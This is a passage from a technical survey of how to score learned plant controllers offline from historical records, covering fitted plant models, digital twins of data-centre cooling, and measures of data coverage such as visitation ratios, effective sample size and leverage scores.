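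Web companies have the same problem when a fixed rule orders the items on a page. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) addresses it by using the randomness in users' clicks. That method depends on the structure of ranking, which has no obvious counterpart in a chiller plant.

A more general solution is to add some randomness to the existing controller before recording the archive. Jiang and Xie mention that operators of one-step decision systems often inject a little random exploration for this purpose. How the randomness is spread across actions matters a great deal. In an example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), 1,000 records from a policy that varied its choice only among the ten most promising actions gave estimates as accurate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose uniformly among all actions. But somebody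 has to guess in advance which actions are promising and what kind of candidate will need testing. For a cooling plant, the guess may be fairly easy. Varying the setpoint by a degree or so on randomly chosen days would be a simple start, if the operator agrees and the building stays comfortable. Adding randomness does not help with an archive that already exists.

Most process engineers have not yet scored learned controllers offline. Bloor and colleagues call off-policy evaluation underexplored in their field, and they describe several applications in which engineers trained a controller on historical data, then adjusted and evaluated it on the running plant. One controller, for the acidity of open algae ponds, learned from the records of a conventional feedback loop and was then adjusted daily during operation. Another, for the temperature of an industrial distillation column, learned first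 from historical records and then from live operation.

The main alternative to weighting is to fit a model of the plant to the archive and run the candidate in it. Liu and colleagues did this for deterministic candidates in 2018, because weighting requires recorded sequences that match such a candidate's actions exactly. They observed that fitted models often give better estimates than weighting in practice, although a model fitted without regard to the candidate may misjudge the candidate's value even with unlimited data.

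## Can a model fitted to the archive stand in for the plant?

A learned plant model predicts the next readings from the current readings and settings, so an engineer can run the candidate policy on it in closed loop, even if the existing controller was deterministic. The model returns predictions even for settings the plant has never used, and its output doesn't show that those predictions are guesses.

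### Running the candidate inside the model

Let $\hat f$ be the fitted model, and let $w_t$ stand for the weather, the occupancy and anything else that no controller affects. These values can come straight from the archive. The back-test then has four steps:

1. Draw a starting state $\hat s_0$ from the archive, such as the readings at midnight on a randomly chosen day.
2. Give the state to the candidate, which chooses an action $a_t = \pi(\hat s_t)$.
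3. Compute the next state, $\hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t, w_t)$, and the cost of the step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the period, then start again from another day.

With $N$ simulated periods of $T$ steps, the candidate's estimated value is the average total:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(\hat s_{t+1}^{\,i}, a_t^{\,i})$$

Unlike replay, back-testing on a fitted plant model can reveal that a candidate policy swings between two settings or lets a building warm up over an afternoon. The same model can also be used to score any number of candidates under any number of cost functions, whereas fitted Q evaluation needs a new regression for every candidate and every cost function.

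### How one-step errors add up

Each prediction is an input to the next one, so an error at nine in the morning is still present in some form at noon. Suppose a model predicts room temperature one hour ahead and is always 0.05 °C too high. If a fraction $g$ of any temperature difference remains after an hour, the error after $n$ hours is

$$e_n = 0.05\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1})$$

| Fraction that remains after an hour | Example | Error after 24 hours |
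|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A room that loses a tenth of any extra warmth each hour | 0.46 °C |
| 1.0 | A perfectly insulated tank | 1.20 °C |
| 1.05 | A reactor whose reaction speeds up as it warms | 2.23 °C |

Buildings mostly belong in the first row, which helps to explain why fitted models are popular there.

A candidate policy's feedback can hide an error in the fitted model. If the model overestimates how warm a room gets, a policy that cools harder in response will hold the predicted temperature near its target, and the error will appear as extra cooling energy that the real plant would not have used. A plausible temperature curve is therefore weak evidence that the energy total is right.

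Engineers can reduce the build-up of error by training the model on long runs instead of single steps. Zhan, Xu and colleagues did this for coal-fired power stations in China in *DeepThermal* (2022). They had one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors, taken every 20 to 30 seconds. During training, they sometimes replaced the recorded input with the network's own previous prediction, so the network also learned from the slightly wrong inputs that a long run produces. They arranged the network's layers in the order of the process, from grinding the coal to burning it to raising steam. The root mean square error was 0.00065 on their scale, against 0.0017 for a standard recurrent network.

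Theory gives a bleak worst case. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, restate a bound from MOReL, a 2020 algorithm that trains controllers inside fitted models. Let $\alpha$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, over all combinations of state and action, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward in one step. Model error can then shift a controller's discounted value by up to

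$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

The denominator is squared because a run has many steps and an error in any of them can affect all the later ones. With a discount factor of 0.98 and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the bound is 49 $R_{\max}$, nearly the largest possible total of 50 $R_{\max}$. Because the maximum covers combinations that nobody has recorded, $\alpha$ cannot be determined from an archive. Real errors tend to be much smaller than the worst case and partly cancel, but only an experiment can show how much smaller they are.

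### An early test on a simulated building

In *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment for building control. They chose a fitted model because most buildings run on deterministic rules.

Their plant was a detailed simulation of a 600 m² space at Carnegie Mellon University. Hot water flowed through its heating system at a constant rate, and the controller chose the water temperature every 15 minutes. The existing controller was proportional, meaning that it raised the water temperature in proportion to how far the room was below its target. Three months of simulated winter operation, from January to March, made up the archive. The cost of each step was

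$$c_t = \eta_t\,(x_{t+1} - x^{\text{set}}_{t+1})^2 + u_t$$

where $x$ is the room temperature, $x^{\text{set}}$ its target and $u$ the water temperature, which stands in for energy use. The comfort weight $\eta_t$ was 3 when people were in the space and 0.1 when they were not.

The ten candidates were snapshots of one neural network trained to imitate the existing controller, taken between the 12th and the 30th pass through its training data. Imitation error fell as training went on, but the costs did not follow the same pattern. The snapshot from the 20th pass had the lowest energy cost and the one from the 30th had the best comfort, so imitation error was a poor guide to which snapshot to install.

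The plant model was a linear autoregressive model that predicted the next room temperature from the last 12 room temperatures, the water temperature and outside influences such as the weather. Its typical error on a different year's weather was 0.14 °C. Chen and colleagues scored each candidate in this model, then ran it in the detailed simulation to find its actual energy use and comfort. The scores were off by 1.84% on average for energy and 14.1% for comfort. Because they were consistently too high, the order of the candidates hardly changed, and the best-scoring candidate was also the best in the detailed simulation.

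The comfort score may be worse partly because the comfort cost is squared. When a room is exactly on target, a model error of 0.3 °C in either direction adds cost. If this excess is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect their ranking, but it matters if the building's owner wants to know whether a candidate will stay within a fixed comfort limit.

To measure uncertainty, Chen and colleagues used the bootstrap, a general statistical technique based on resampling. They drew rows from the archive at random, with replacement, until they had a new data set of the original size, then fitted a new model to it and scored the candidate again. After 100 rounds they had 100 scores, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile served as a 95% interval. The same scores gave a correction for bias. If $\hat V$ is the original score and $\bar V^*$ the average of the 100, the bootstrap's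 estimate of the bias is $\bar V^* - \hat V$, and the corrected score is

$$\hat V_{\text{corrected}} = 2\hat V - \bar V^*$$

In the example described in detail, the interval contained the true energy cost but not the true comfort cost. The correction barely changed either score, although both were visibly biased.

Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this. Every resample uses the same model formula, so the bootstrap cannot show that the formula is wrong. Every resample also comes from the same archive, so it has the same gaps. Candidate B in the invented cooling plant illustrates both problems. Suppose the saving from warmer water, estimated from the 60 low-load hours at 8 °C, is between 8 and 12 kWh an hour, and the regression assumes the same saving at high load. The bootstrap interval for B then runs from about 128 to 132 kWh. If a high-load hour at 8 °C really uses 205 kWh, B's true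 figure is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 205 = 136 kWh, which is worse than candidate A. The bootstrap cannot reveal this error because none of the 100 resamples contains a high-load hour at 8 °C.

The study was an easy test in some respects. All ten candidates imitated the controller that had produced the data, so the model rarely had to predict conditions far from those in its records. The archive was also simulated, so it had no faulty sensor readings. The study shows that a simple model can rank similar candidates correctly, but a candidate that saves energy by doing something new is harder to score.

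### Accurate models that miss the effect of the settings

Prediction error on the archive measures how accurate a model is at the settings the existing controller used. A back-test depends on the model's predictions at other settings, where its accuracy can be unrelated to its accuracy on the archive.

Suppose a rule always sets a pump's speed $a$ to exactly twice the cooling load $s$, and that the plant's true energy use is $3s + a$. Every row of the archive then satisfies $a = 2s$, and at least three formulas fit all of the rows perfectly:

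| Formula for energy | Load 10, speed 20 (in the archive) | Load 10, speed 15 (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| $3s + a$ (true) | 50 | 45 |
| $5s$ | 50 | 50 |
| $7s - a$ | 50 | 55 |

The second formula leaves out the pump, and the third predicts that slowing the pump wastes energy. More rows from the same rule would not distinguish the three formulas, and neither would a test on held-out rows, because those rows also have $a = 2s$. A candidate that learned from the third formula would run the pump at full speed.

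At the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues, the old rules had kept many settings constant. When the team changed a setting in the input of an early network, the prediction often stayed the same, as it would with the formula that leaves out the pump. These networks predicted energy directly instead of stepping through the readings one at a time, but a step-by-step model fitted to the same rows would have the same problem.

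The team addressed this with tests modelled on software unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Each test starts from a recorded row, changes one setting, holds everything else fixed, and compares the change in the network's prediction with the change engineers expect. One test started from a row where the chilled-water setpoint was 42 °F (about 5.6 °C) and raised and lowered it by half a degree Fahrenheit.

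Another expected relationship concerned the number of chillers in use. In mild weather and at a load of about 700 kW, two chillers need more power than one because both run well below capacity, but at about 2,800 kW two need less. Luo and colleagues got these expectations from cooling specialists and from the archive, comparing only rows with similar weather and load. This gave them a few dozen relationships, and they generated many tests from each.

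To compare whole models, they reduced the tests to one number. For a relationship $r$ and a recorded row $d$, let $\Delta\hat y_{d,r}$ be the predicted change and $\Delta y_{d,r}$ the expected one. The score is

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathbb{E}_d\,\frac{|\Delta\hat y_{d,r} - \Delta y_{d,r}|}{k_r}\right]$$

where the constant $k_r$ puts the relationships on a common scale. For most of them, $k_r$ was the standard deviation of the expected change. For energy, the team picked a value by hand, because the weather caused most of the variation. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model, ahead of ordinary prediction error.

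To make the networks respond to the settings, Luo and colleagues cut the readings from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own sets of inputs. Scores on the unit tests improved a great deal, but prediction error sometimes rose. They accepted the higher error because the controller chooses between settings, which requires predicting the difference each one makes.

Even then, the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps, which carry heat from the chillers to the cooling towers and use a lot of power, affected total energy use. The team solved this by discarding all the records from the old rules and training only on data that the learned controller had produced while running the plant. The old rules had produced roughly ten times as much data, but the learned controller had deliberately tried a range of settings. The team's explanation is that settings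 under the old rules moved together or did not move at all, so a network could not separate their effects. They could not test this properly because the weather and the equipment changed too much during the live experiments to compare two versions of the system.

The unit tests have limits too. Each one changes only one setting, so it can miss an error that appears only when two settings change together. The expected answers came partly from the same archive, and for a setting that never varied, the only standard is the engineers' judgement. Still, the tests take little effort, need no live operation, and would have caught both wrong formulas in the table above.

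### Physics built into the model

Another approach is to design the model so that some wrong answers are impossible. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) require that more heating in a room, or warmer air outdoors or in a neighbouring room, raise the room's predicted temperature at every later step. They found that ordinary neural networks could fit a building's temperature records very accurately while violating these requirements.

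Their own model adds two parts together, $T_t = D_t + E_t$. The first part, $D$, is a neural network that sees the sunshine, the time of day and similar inputs, but never the heating power. The second part, $E$, keeps an account of heat:

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + a_h u_t - b\,(T_t - T^{\text{out}}_t) - \sum_{z} c_z\,(T_t - T^{z}_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the heating power, $T^{\text{out}}$ the outdoor temperature and $T^{z}$ the temperature of neighbouring room $z$. Cooling has its own constant. The constants $a_h$, $b$ and $c_z$ are positive, and their sizes are learned in training. Because heating enters the model only through $a_h u_t$, the network cannot learn that heating cools a room. On a building with three zones, these models were 17% to 35% more accurate than other physically consistent methods, and also outperformed ordinary neural networks.

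An earlier study, *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021), tested a single-room version of the model on heating patterns that the archive did not contain. It compared predictions under the recorded heating, part of it, and none. The predicted temperatures separated as soon as the heating came on, and the gap slowly closed after it went off, as it would in a real room. Engineers can use the same test to check any plant model over a whole run.

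Rules of this kind fix the direction of an effect but not its size. If the heating hardly varied in the archive, $a_h$ will be positive but may still be badly wrong. Somebody also has to choose the right rules, and a rule that holds for a single machine can be false for the whole plant. In the invented plant, chillers need less power to make warmer chilled water, but warmer water carries away less heat per litre, so the pumps may have to move more of it. A rule that warmer chilled water never raises the plant's energy use could therefore be wrong. In a simulated data centre, Zhang and colleagues found that their best controller chose colder chilled water than the usual rules did. The chillers used more power and the pumps less, and the total fell.

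### Digital twins and a year of telemetry

A digital twin is a model that engineers fit to one plant and keep up to date with its data. Several recent studies use twins or simpler fitted models to estimate, before anyone changes a setting, how much energy a data centre could save. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy saved. Two studies of a single plant show how wide the gap can be.

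In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) used 49,869 rows of 2023 records, at ten-minute intervals, from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They fitted decision trees that predict the power drawn by the pumps, fans and other supporting equipment, constrained so that more coolant flow or more heat never lowers the prediction. The average error on held-out rows was 0.026 MW, against a typical draw of 0.6 to 0.8 MW. They chose those rows at random, so most have a near-identical neighbour in the training data, which makes the test easier than predicting a new month.

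They then counted any power above the prediction as waste and any power below it as zero, which gave 85.2 MWh of waste for the year. Model error alone would produce about the same total. The average absolute error was 0.0206 MW over all rows. Because the errors average out to nearly zero, about half of that, 0.0103 MW, comes from rows where the plant drew more than predicted. Over the 8,300 recorded hours, this adds up to about 86 MWh. The paper argues that random errors largely cancel over a year, but setting the negative differences to zero prevents this. Some of the 85 MWh may be real waste, but the calculation cannot separate it from error.

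To estimate savings, they tried small changes at every ten-minute step, raising the supply water by up to 1.5 °C and cutting flow by up to 10%. They kept the change with the lowest predicted power, provided that it passed a set of safety limits. The saving was the measured power minus this prediction, so model error entered here too. The total depended heavily on which savings they counted:

| Savings counted | Estimated saving in 2023 |
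|---|---|
| All changes within the safety limits | 126.8 MWh |
| The same, capped at each interval's estimated waste | 82.1 MWh |
| Only changes that were large enough, within the usual operating range and not too frequent | 13.4 MWh |

The first figure is about 2% of the equipment's annual energy use and the last is about 0.2%. The calculation also treated each step independently and held the temperature of the returning water fixed, although the same servers would return warmer water at a lower flow. Jadhav and Liu state that they have not validated the method in closed loop.

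The second study covers the same plant and year but uses a digital twin based on physical equations. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, estimate that better control of flow and supply temperature would save 27.8% of the energy used by the pumps and cooling-tower fans, or about 505 MWh. This controller had far more freedom than the one in the first study, so a larger figure is to be expected, but its reliability depends on the twin.

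In validation, the twin predicted the temperature of the returning water with errors below 2.7%, but it calculated that temperature from the recorded heat load, which was not measured. The compilers of the data set had computed the heat load from the same water temperatures, using a fixed heat capacity. Jadhav and Liu noticed this and used a heat capacity about 6% lower so that the test would not be circular. They call the remaining gap a genuine test of prediction, but it seems closer to a test of arithmetic, because the change makes every predicted temperature rise about 6% too large, whatever the plant does. In the busiest loop the average rise was 13.8 °C, which gives an error of 0.8 °C, close to the typical error of 0.9 °C that they report.

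The saving depends on pump and fan power, which the validation did not check. The pump formula assumes that power grows with the cube of the flow. If it grows with the square, the saving falls to 21.3%. Fans use 73% of the baseline energy, and the paper describes its fan savings as right in direction but not exact.

Zhang and colleagues checked power as well as temperature. They calibrated a twin of a working data centre to its records, with average errors of 1.11% for chiller power, 2.89% for chilled-water pump power and 1.86% for the whole cooling plant. In the twin, their best controller used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based one. The error in total power is nearly half that saving. Much of the error will cancel if it affects both controllers equally, but this can't be confirmed by comparing the twin with past records, because the new controller runs the equipment differently.

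### Candidates that profit from the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also trained their controllers in the same twin that scored them. Training favors whatever lowers the predicted cost, including some errors in the model. Suppose 100 settings all really use 100 kWh, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 kWh. The lowest of the 100 predictions will be about 95 kWh on average, so choosing that setting appears to save 5% but actually saves nothing. The effect is larger outside the recorded region, where the model's errors are larger. Swazinna (2023), in *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy which leaves that region will do much worse on the real system than the model estimates. His methods therefore keep the policy close to the existing controller.

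Fitting a second model on different months and using it only for scoring would remove part of the problem, but both models would still share errors caused by settings missing from both sets of months.

Zhan and colleagues tried to detect unreliable predictions one at a time. They added small random disturbances to the model's inputs and discarded a simulated step if the output varied too much. They kept the other steps but reduced the reward for combinations of state and action that they estimated to be rare in the archive, so a prediction outside the data could still count if the model was stable there. They used these filters for training, but an engineer could use them in a back-test and report what share of the simulated steps fail. MOReL is stricter and ends a simulated run with a fixed penalty as soon as the candidate reaches a combination where the model is uncertain.

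Zhan and colleagues also tried their controller on a real power station, in tests of 60 to 90 minutes during which operators followed its recommendations. Combustion efficiency rose by up to 0.52 percentage points. They compared the readings with those at the start of each test, not with the fitted model's predictions, so the tests do not show how accurately the model would have scored the controller.

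## Which actions and conditions does the archive cover?

Every method described so far can score candidate B, although the archive has no high-load hour with a setpoint of 8 °C. Weighting leaves those hours out, and a regression or a fitted plant model extrapolates to them. Before relying on any score, an engineer has to find out which actions the candidate would take in which situations, and how many records the archive has of each combination.

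### Coverage depends on the candidate

The visitation ratio $\omega(s,a)$, used earlier to reweight records, also gives the formal definition of coverage. It is the share of its time that the candidate would spend in a combination of state and action, divided by that combination's share of the archive's rows. Theorists usually reduce the ratios to one number, either the largest ratio or the mean squared ratio:

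$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\,\omega(s,a) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{sq}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\omega(s,a)^2\big]$$

Both equal 1 when the candidate would do exactly what the archive records, and both grow as the two diverge.

| Load and setpoint | Share of archive | Share of A's time | Share of B's time | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 6 °C | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Low, 8 °C | 6% | 60% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
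| High, 6 °C | 40% | 40% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| High, 8 °C | 0% | 0% | 40% | not needed | infinite |

For candidate A, the largest ratio is 10 and the mean squared ratio is 0.06 × 10² + 0.40 × 1² = 6.4. For candidate B, both are infinite because evaluating it requires high-load hours at 8 °C, which the archive lacks. Evaluating A does not require them.

Some theoretical results require much broader coverage. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes single-policy coverage, which limits the ratio for one policy, from all-policy coverage, which limits it for every possible policy. All-policy coverage is hard to achieve because almost every combination of conditions and actions is reachable under some policy. Choosing every action at random would provide it in principle, but a plant with twelve settings of five values each has about 244 million possible actions. At one row every five minutes, trying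 each of them once would take more than 2,300 years.

An algorithm that searches for a good controller has some reason to want broad coverage, since it compares many policies. Even there, Rawat reports a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that covering the best policy is enough. If the archive does not cover that policy, no algorithm can guarantee a result better than the existing controller. In a back-test the candidate is already fixed, so only its own coverage matters. (A team that scores twenty candidates and installs the winner needs coverage of all twenty, because a badly covered one may win by error.)

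The share of time the candidate would spend in each situation is harder to obtain than the archive's, because the candidate has never run and replay cannot show which situations it would cause. If A's warmer water left heat in the rooms, the load might climb to 1,100 kW on afternoons when the archived load never exceeded 900 kW, and no measure based on replayed rows would show this. Running the candidate in a learned plant model gives an estimate of those situations, but the estimate includes the model's errors.

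### Counts, randomness and maps

The simplest measure is the number of distinct combinations of state and action, $u(D)$. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides it by the same count for a reference data set $D_{\text{ref}}$ of equal size:

$$\text{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})}$$

This count is useful for comparing archives from one plant, such as those from two different years. For large logs, the paper estimates it with HyperLogLog, an algorithm that needs little memory. But a combination with one record counts as much as one with 500. Readings with several decimals hardly ever repeat, so an engineer must first group them into bands, and the count then depends on how wide the bands are. The count is also the same for every candidate. The invented archive, for example, has three of the four possible combinations whether the team is testing A or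 B.

Another measure asks how much the recorded actions varied in similar situations. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fit a neural network that predicts the mean and the standard deviation of the recorded action in each state, then average the standard deviations over the archive:

$$\text{EAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\sigma(s_i)$$

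A result near zero indicates that the existing controller was close to deterministic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that each state then comes with a single action, so a learner has to extrapolate to any other. An average can hide this problem when it affects only some states. In the invented plant, the setpoint has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C at low load and zero at high load, and the mean of 0.36 °C doesn't reveal the lack of variation at high load. Swazinna and colleagues add that their network tends to overestimate the randomness in states the archive rarely contains, which are the ones an engineer worries about most. A fixed rule can also look random if it depends on a reading that nobody stored.

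An occupancy map avoids averaging by dividing two quantities into bands, drawing them as a grid, and shading each cell by its number of rows. With the candidate's actions drawn on top, an operator can immediately see where they fall in cells with few or no rows. Maps work well for two quantities, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* notes that such plots become difficult in systems with many dimensions.

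The usual shortcut, which treats everything between the minimum and maximum of each sensor and setting as covered, can miss combinations that never occur in the archive. The invented archive passes this check because the load runs over its full range and the setpoint takes both of its values, yet candidate B would spend 400 of 1,000 hours in an empty cell. The gap is larger for a pump that always runs at twice the load. If load and speed each have ten bands, every band is occupied, but the rows fill only 10 of the 100 cells. The networks of Luo and colleagues that ignored the settings had learned from records of this kind.

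Maps of two quantities at a time can also hide gaps in coverage. Suppose a plant has three settings, each either low or high, and the old rules always put an even number of them on high. The archive then contains only four of the eight combinations. Every map of two settings still has all four cells filled, even though half of the eight combinations are missing.

Swazinna and colleagues tested a simple measure of state coverage. They took the box spanned by the recorded minimum and maximum of each state variable and divided its volume by that of the box of all possible values. They found no correlation between this ratio and either the amount of exploration or the performance of the learned policies, and dropped the measure.

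### Distances, classifiers and leverage

The remaining measures compare the archive with a particular candidate. One takes each situation $s$, finds the $k$ most similar situations in the archive, $N_k(s)$, and measures how far the candidate's action lies from the nearest action recorded there:

$$g(s) = \min_{j \in N_k(s)} \big\lVert \pi(s) - a_j \big\rVert$$

For candidate B, this distance is 2 °C at every high-load hour, so the measure identifies every hour in the gap. The engineer has to decide what counts as similar and choose $k$. With $k = 10$, a low-load hour has a 35% chance that none of its neighbours was at 8 °C, and candidate A would then appear to be in a gap even though the archive has 60 records there. With $k = 50$, the chance falls to 0.5%, but the neighbours are less similar.

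A classifier can estimate the visitation ratio directly. An engineer mixes the archive's rows with an equal number of rows showing the candidate's behaviour, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If $p(s,a)$ is the predicted probability that a row came from the candidate, the estimated ratio is

$$\hat\omega(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{1 - p(s,a)}$$

At low load and 8 °C, the invented plant has 600 candidate rows and 60 archive rows, so $p$ is 0.91 and the ratio is 10, which matches the row counts. The classifier method works with many sensors and doesn't require knowing the old control rule. But a fitted classifier rarely outputs exactly 1. At high load and 8 °C, it might give B a probability of 0.98, so the ratio would be 49 instead of infinite and a gap would look like thin coverage. The classifier can also separate the rows by trivial differences. If operators always entered setpoints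 in half degrees and the candidate sets 7.31 °C, the classifier can identify the candidate's rows from the decimals alone.

Leverage scores come from linear regression. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of features, meaning numbers calculated from the readings and the action. The leverage of a planned action is

$$h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}\phi(s,a)$$

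where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. If every combination has its own feature and $\lambda$ is negligible, the leverage is 1 divided by the number of records, so it is 1/60 for low load at 8 °C and grows without limit for high load at 8 °C. Steier recommends leverage scores and estimated visitation ratios as the two things to compute before trusting an archive.

Their weakness is that they depend on the choice of features. For example, the regression used earlier scored candidate B at 130 kWh by adding a load effect and a setpoint effect. With those features, the leverage of the empty cell is 1/400 + 1/60 + 1/540 = 0.021, which is what 48 records in that cell would give, although the archive has none there.

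### Effective sample size

The effective sample size converts the weights into a number of records. For weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Candidate A's weights add up to 60 × 10 + 400 × 1 = 1,000, and their squares to 60 × 100 + 400 × 1 = 6,400. The 1,000 recorded hours therefore provide about as much information about A as 1,000² / 6,400 = 156 hours of running A. Most of the loss occurs because 60 records have to represent 600 low-load hours. If the existing controller had set 8 °C in half of those hours instead of a tenth, the effective sample size would have been 625.

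The sum of the weights should be close to the number of records, but candidate B's weights add up to only 600. The shortfall of 400 comes from the hours in the gap. The effective sample size doesn't show this shortfall, because the formula gives 600² / 6,000 = 60, which looks like a small but usable sample. An engineer who reports the effective sample size should therefore report the sum of the weights next to it.

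The effective sample size can drop sharply when it is calculated over whole runs. In Rawat's log of twelve bus-engine runs, only one run had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size was 1. The estimate can also be too high, because records taken a few minutes apart are nearly alike and because very large weights may be so rare that none appear in the archive.

### Do these measures predict good controllers?

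Researchers have tested several of these measures by training controllers on different data sets and then running them. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control in Manufacturing Processes*, Nievas, Espinosa-Leal and colleagues varied the amount of exploration in a simulated press-hardening line, where a press shapes and cools hot steel sheets. For each part, the controller chose a forming time and a cooling time of 5, 10 or 15 seconds each, giving nine possible actions. A part counted as defective if it left the press above 160 °C.

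An expert controller, trained on two million simulated steps, produced five data sets of 20,000 steps. A random choice replaced the controller's own in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, from 0 to 0.8. A policy was then trained on each data set with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. The table gives the total production time for 2,500 parts. Fixed timing, the usual practice in industry, took 75,000 seconds. The last two columns give importance weights calculated from $\varepsilon$, assuming the random choice was uniform. One is for a candidate that repeats the expert's choice, and the other is for a candidate that makes a particular different choice.

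| Random share $\varepsilon$ | Production time | Saving over fixed timing | Weight, expert's choice | Weight, another choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67,800 s | 9.60% | 1 | infinite |
| 0.2 | 67,690 s | 9.75% | 1.2 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 67,495 s | 10.01% | 1.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.6 | 68,045 s | 9.27% | 2.1 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 72,735 s | 3.02% | 3.5 | 11 |

Because the size of the data set was fixed, more randomness meant better coverage of alternatives but fewer records of good operation. The best result came from the middle of the range, but the first four policies are within 1% of each other, and with one policy per data set their order may be luck. The sharp drop at 0.8 is less likely to be luck. The expert took 68,090 seconds and made two defective parts, while none of the learned policies made any. Nievas and colleagues left data from the fixed timing out of training because it contained no exploration,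 but many real plants have only that kind of archive.

Swazinna and colleagues compared their measure of randomness with published results on 28 benchmark data sets. They calculated the rank correlation between the measure and how far the learned policies improved on the average performance in each set. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. It was 0.13 on the 16 sets from a simulation of industrial control. Without the five sets recorded under a bad controller it was 0.83, because random actions had outperformed that controller and left less room for improvement. Leaving out sets after seeing the result favors the measure, and on 12 sets of simulated walking robots the correlation was only 0.39. A cruder indicator, the gap between the best and the average run in the data, had higher correlations of 0.91 on the industrial sets and 0.59 on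 the robot sets.

The largest of these studies suggests that the coverage needed depends on the learning algorithm. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* produced 150 data sets from six small simulated tasks, all deterministic games or toy problems, and trained nine algorithms on each data set five times, for 6,750 training runs. Algorithms free to choose any action needed many distinct combinations of conditions and actions. Simple imitation needed good runs in the data, and methods that stay close to the existing controller did well with either.

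In factory scheduling, coverage seemed to matter most. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, trained schedulers on data from dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm, from both, and from random choices. The random schedules took 28% longer than the best known ones, but they contained 7.7 times as many distinct combinations of condition and action as the dispatching-rule schedules. The scheduler trained on them came within 10.7% of the best known schedules, compared with 12.3% for the one trained on dispatching-rule data and 13.1% for the one trained on genetic-algorithm data. Across all their data sets, this gap tended to be smaller when the data contained more distinct combinations (rank correlation −0.946). The gap was not significantly correlated with the quality of the recorded schedules (0.157) or the distance to the ten nearest records (0.578).

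This result relies on two features of scheduling. The rewards at each step add up exactly to the final objective, and every run has the same length. Van Remmerden and colleagues tested these features by removing them. When they ended runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, the random data became the worst source, with a gap of 39% compared with 27% for the dispatching rules. A cooling plant roughly has the first feature because it meters its energy use continuously. It lacks the second because safety trips and operator interventions cut runs short. Nobody would let a plant run on random settings for months, either.

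All these studies compare archives to find which is best to learn from. A back-test has one archive and several candidate policies, so a measure that ignores the candidate cannot rank them. A plant's archive could contain many distinct combinations of actions and conditions and still have no record of the one setting that a candidate uses all summer.

### Competing definitions

Theorists agree that the archive must cover the candidate, but not on how to measure it. The largest ratio is the oldest choice and the strictest, because one rare combination can make it enormous. The mean squared ratio is more forgiving. Both treat every combination as separate, so neither gives any credit for what a record at 490 kW reveals about an hour at 480 kW. Measures based on features do, and their results change with the features. For the whole of a candidate's operation, the standard version of the leverage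 score is

$$C_{\text{lin}}(\pi) = (\phi^\pi)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\phi^\pi$$

where $\phi^\pi$ is the candidate's average feature list and $\Sigma$ is the archive's average of $\phi\phi^\top$.

| Measure of coverage | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest visitation ratio | 10 | infinite |
| Mean squared ratio | 6.4 | infinite |
| Leverage form, one feature per combination | 6.4 | infinite |
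| Leverage form, load and setpoint effects added | 6.4 | 17.4 |

Any of these can be too weak if the learning method's other assumptions fail. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) asked whether all-policy coverage is enough when the family of functions contains the true value function. According to Che's summary of later results, it is not enough if the archive consists of separately sampled steps, but it is enough if the archive consists of whole runs or if Bellman completeness also holds.

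Without Bellman completeness, even linear methods had no agreed definition. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, take up a classic method called LSTDQ, which assumes that the Q-function is a weighted sum of features and finds the weights $\theta$ by solving one set of linear equations, $A\theta = b$, with

$$A = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\phi(s,a)\big(\phi(s,a) - \gamma\,\phi(s',\pi(s'))\big)^\top\Big]$$

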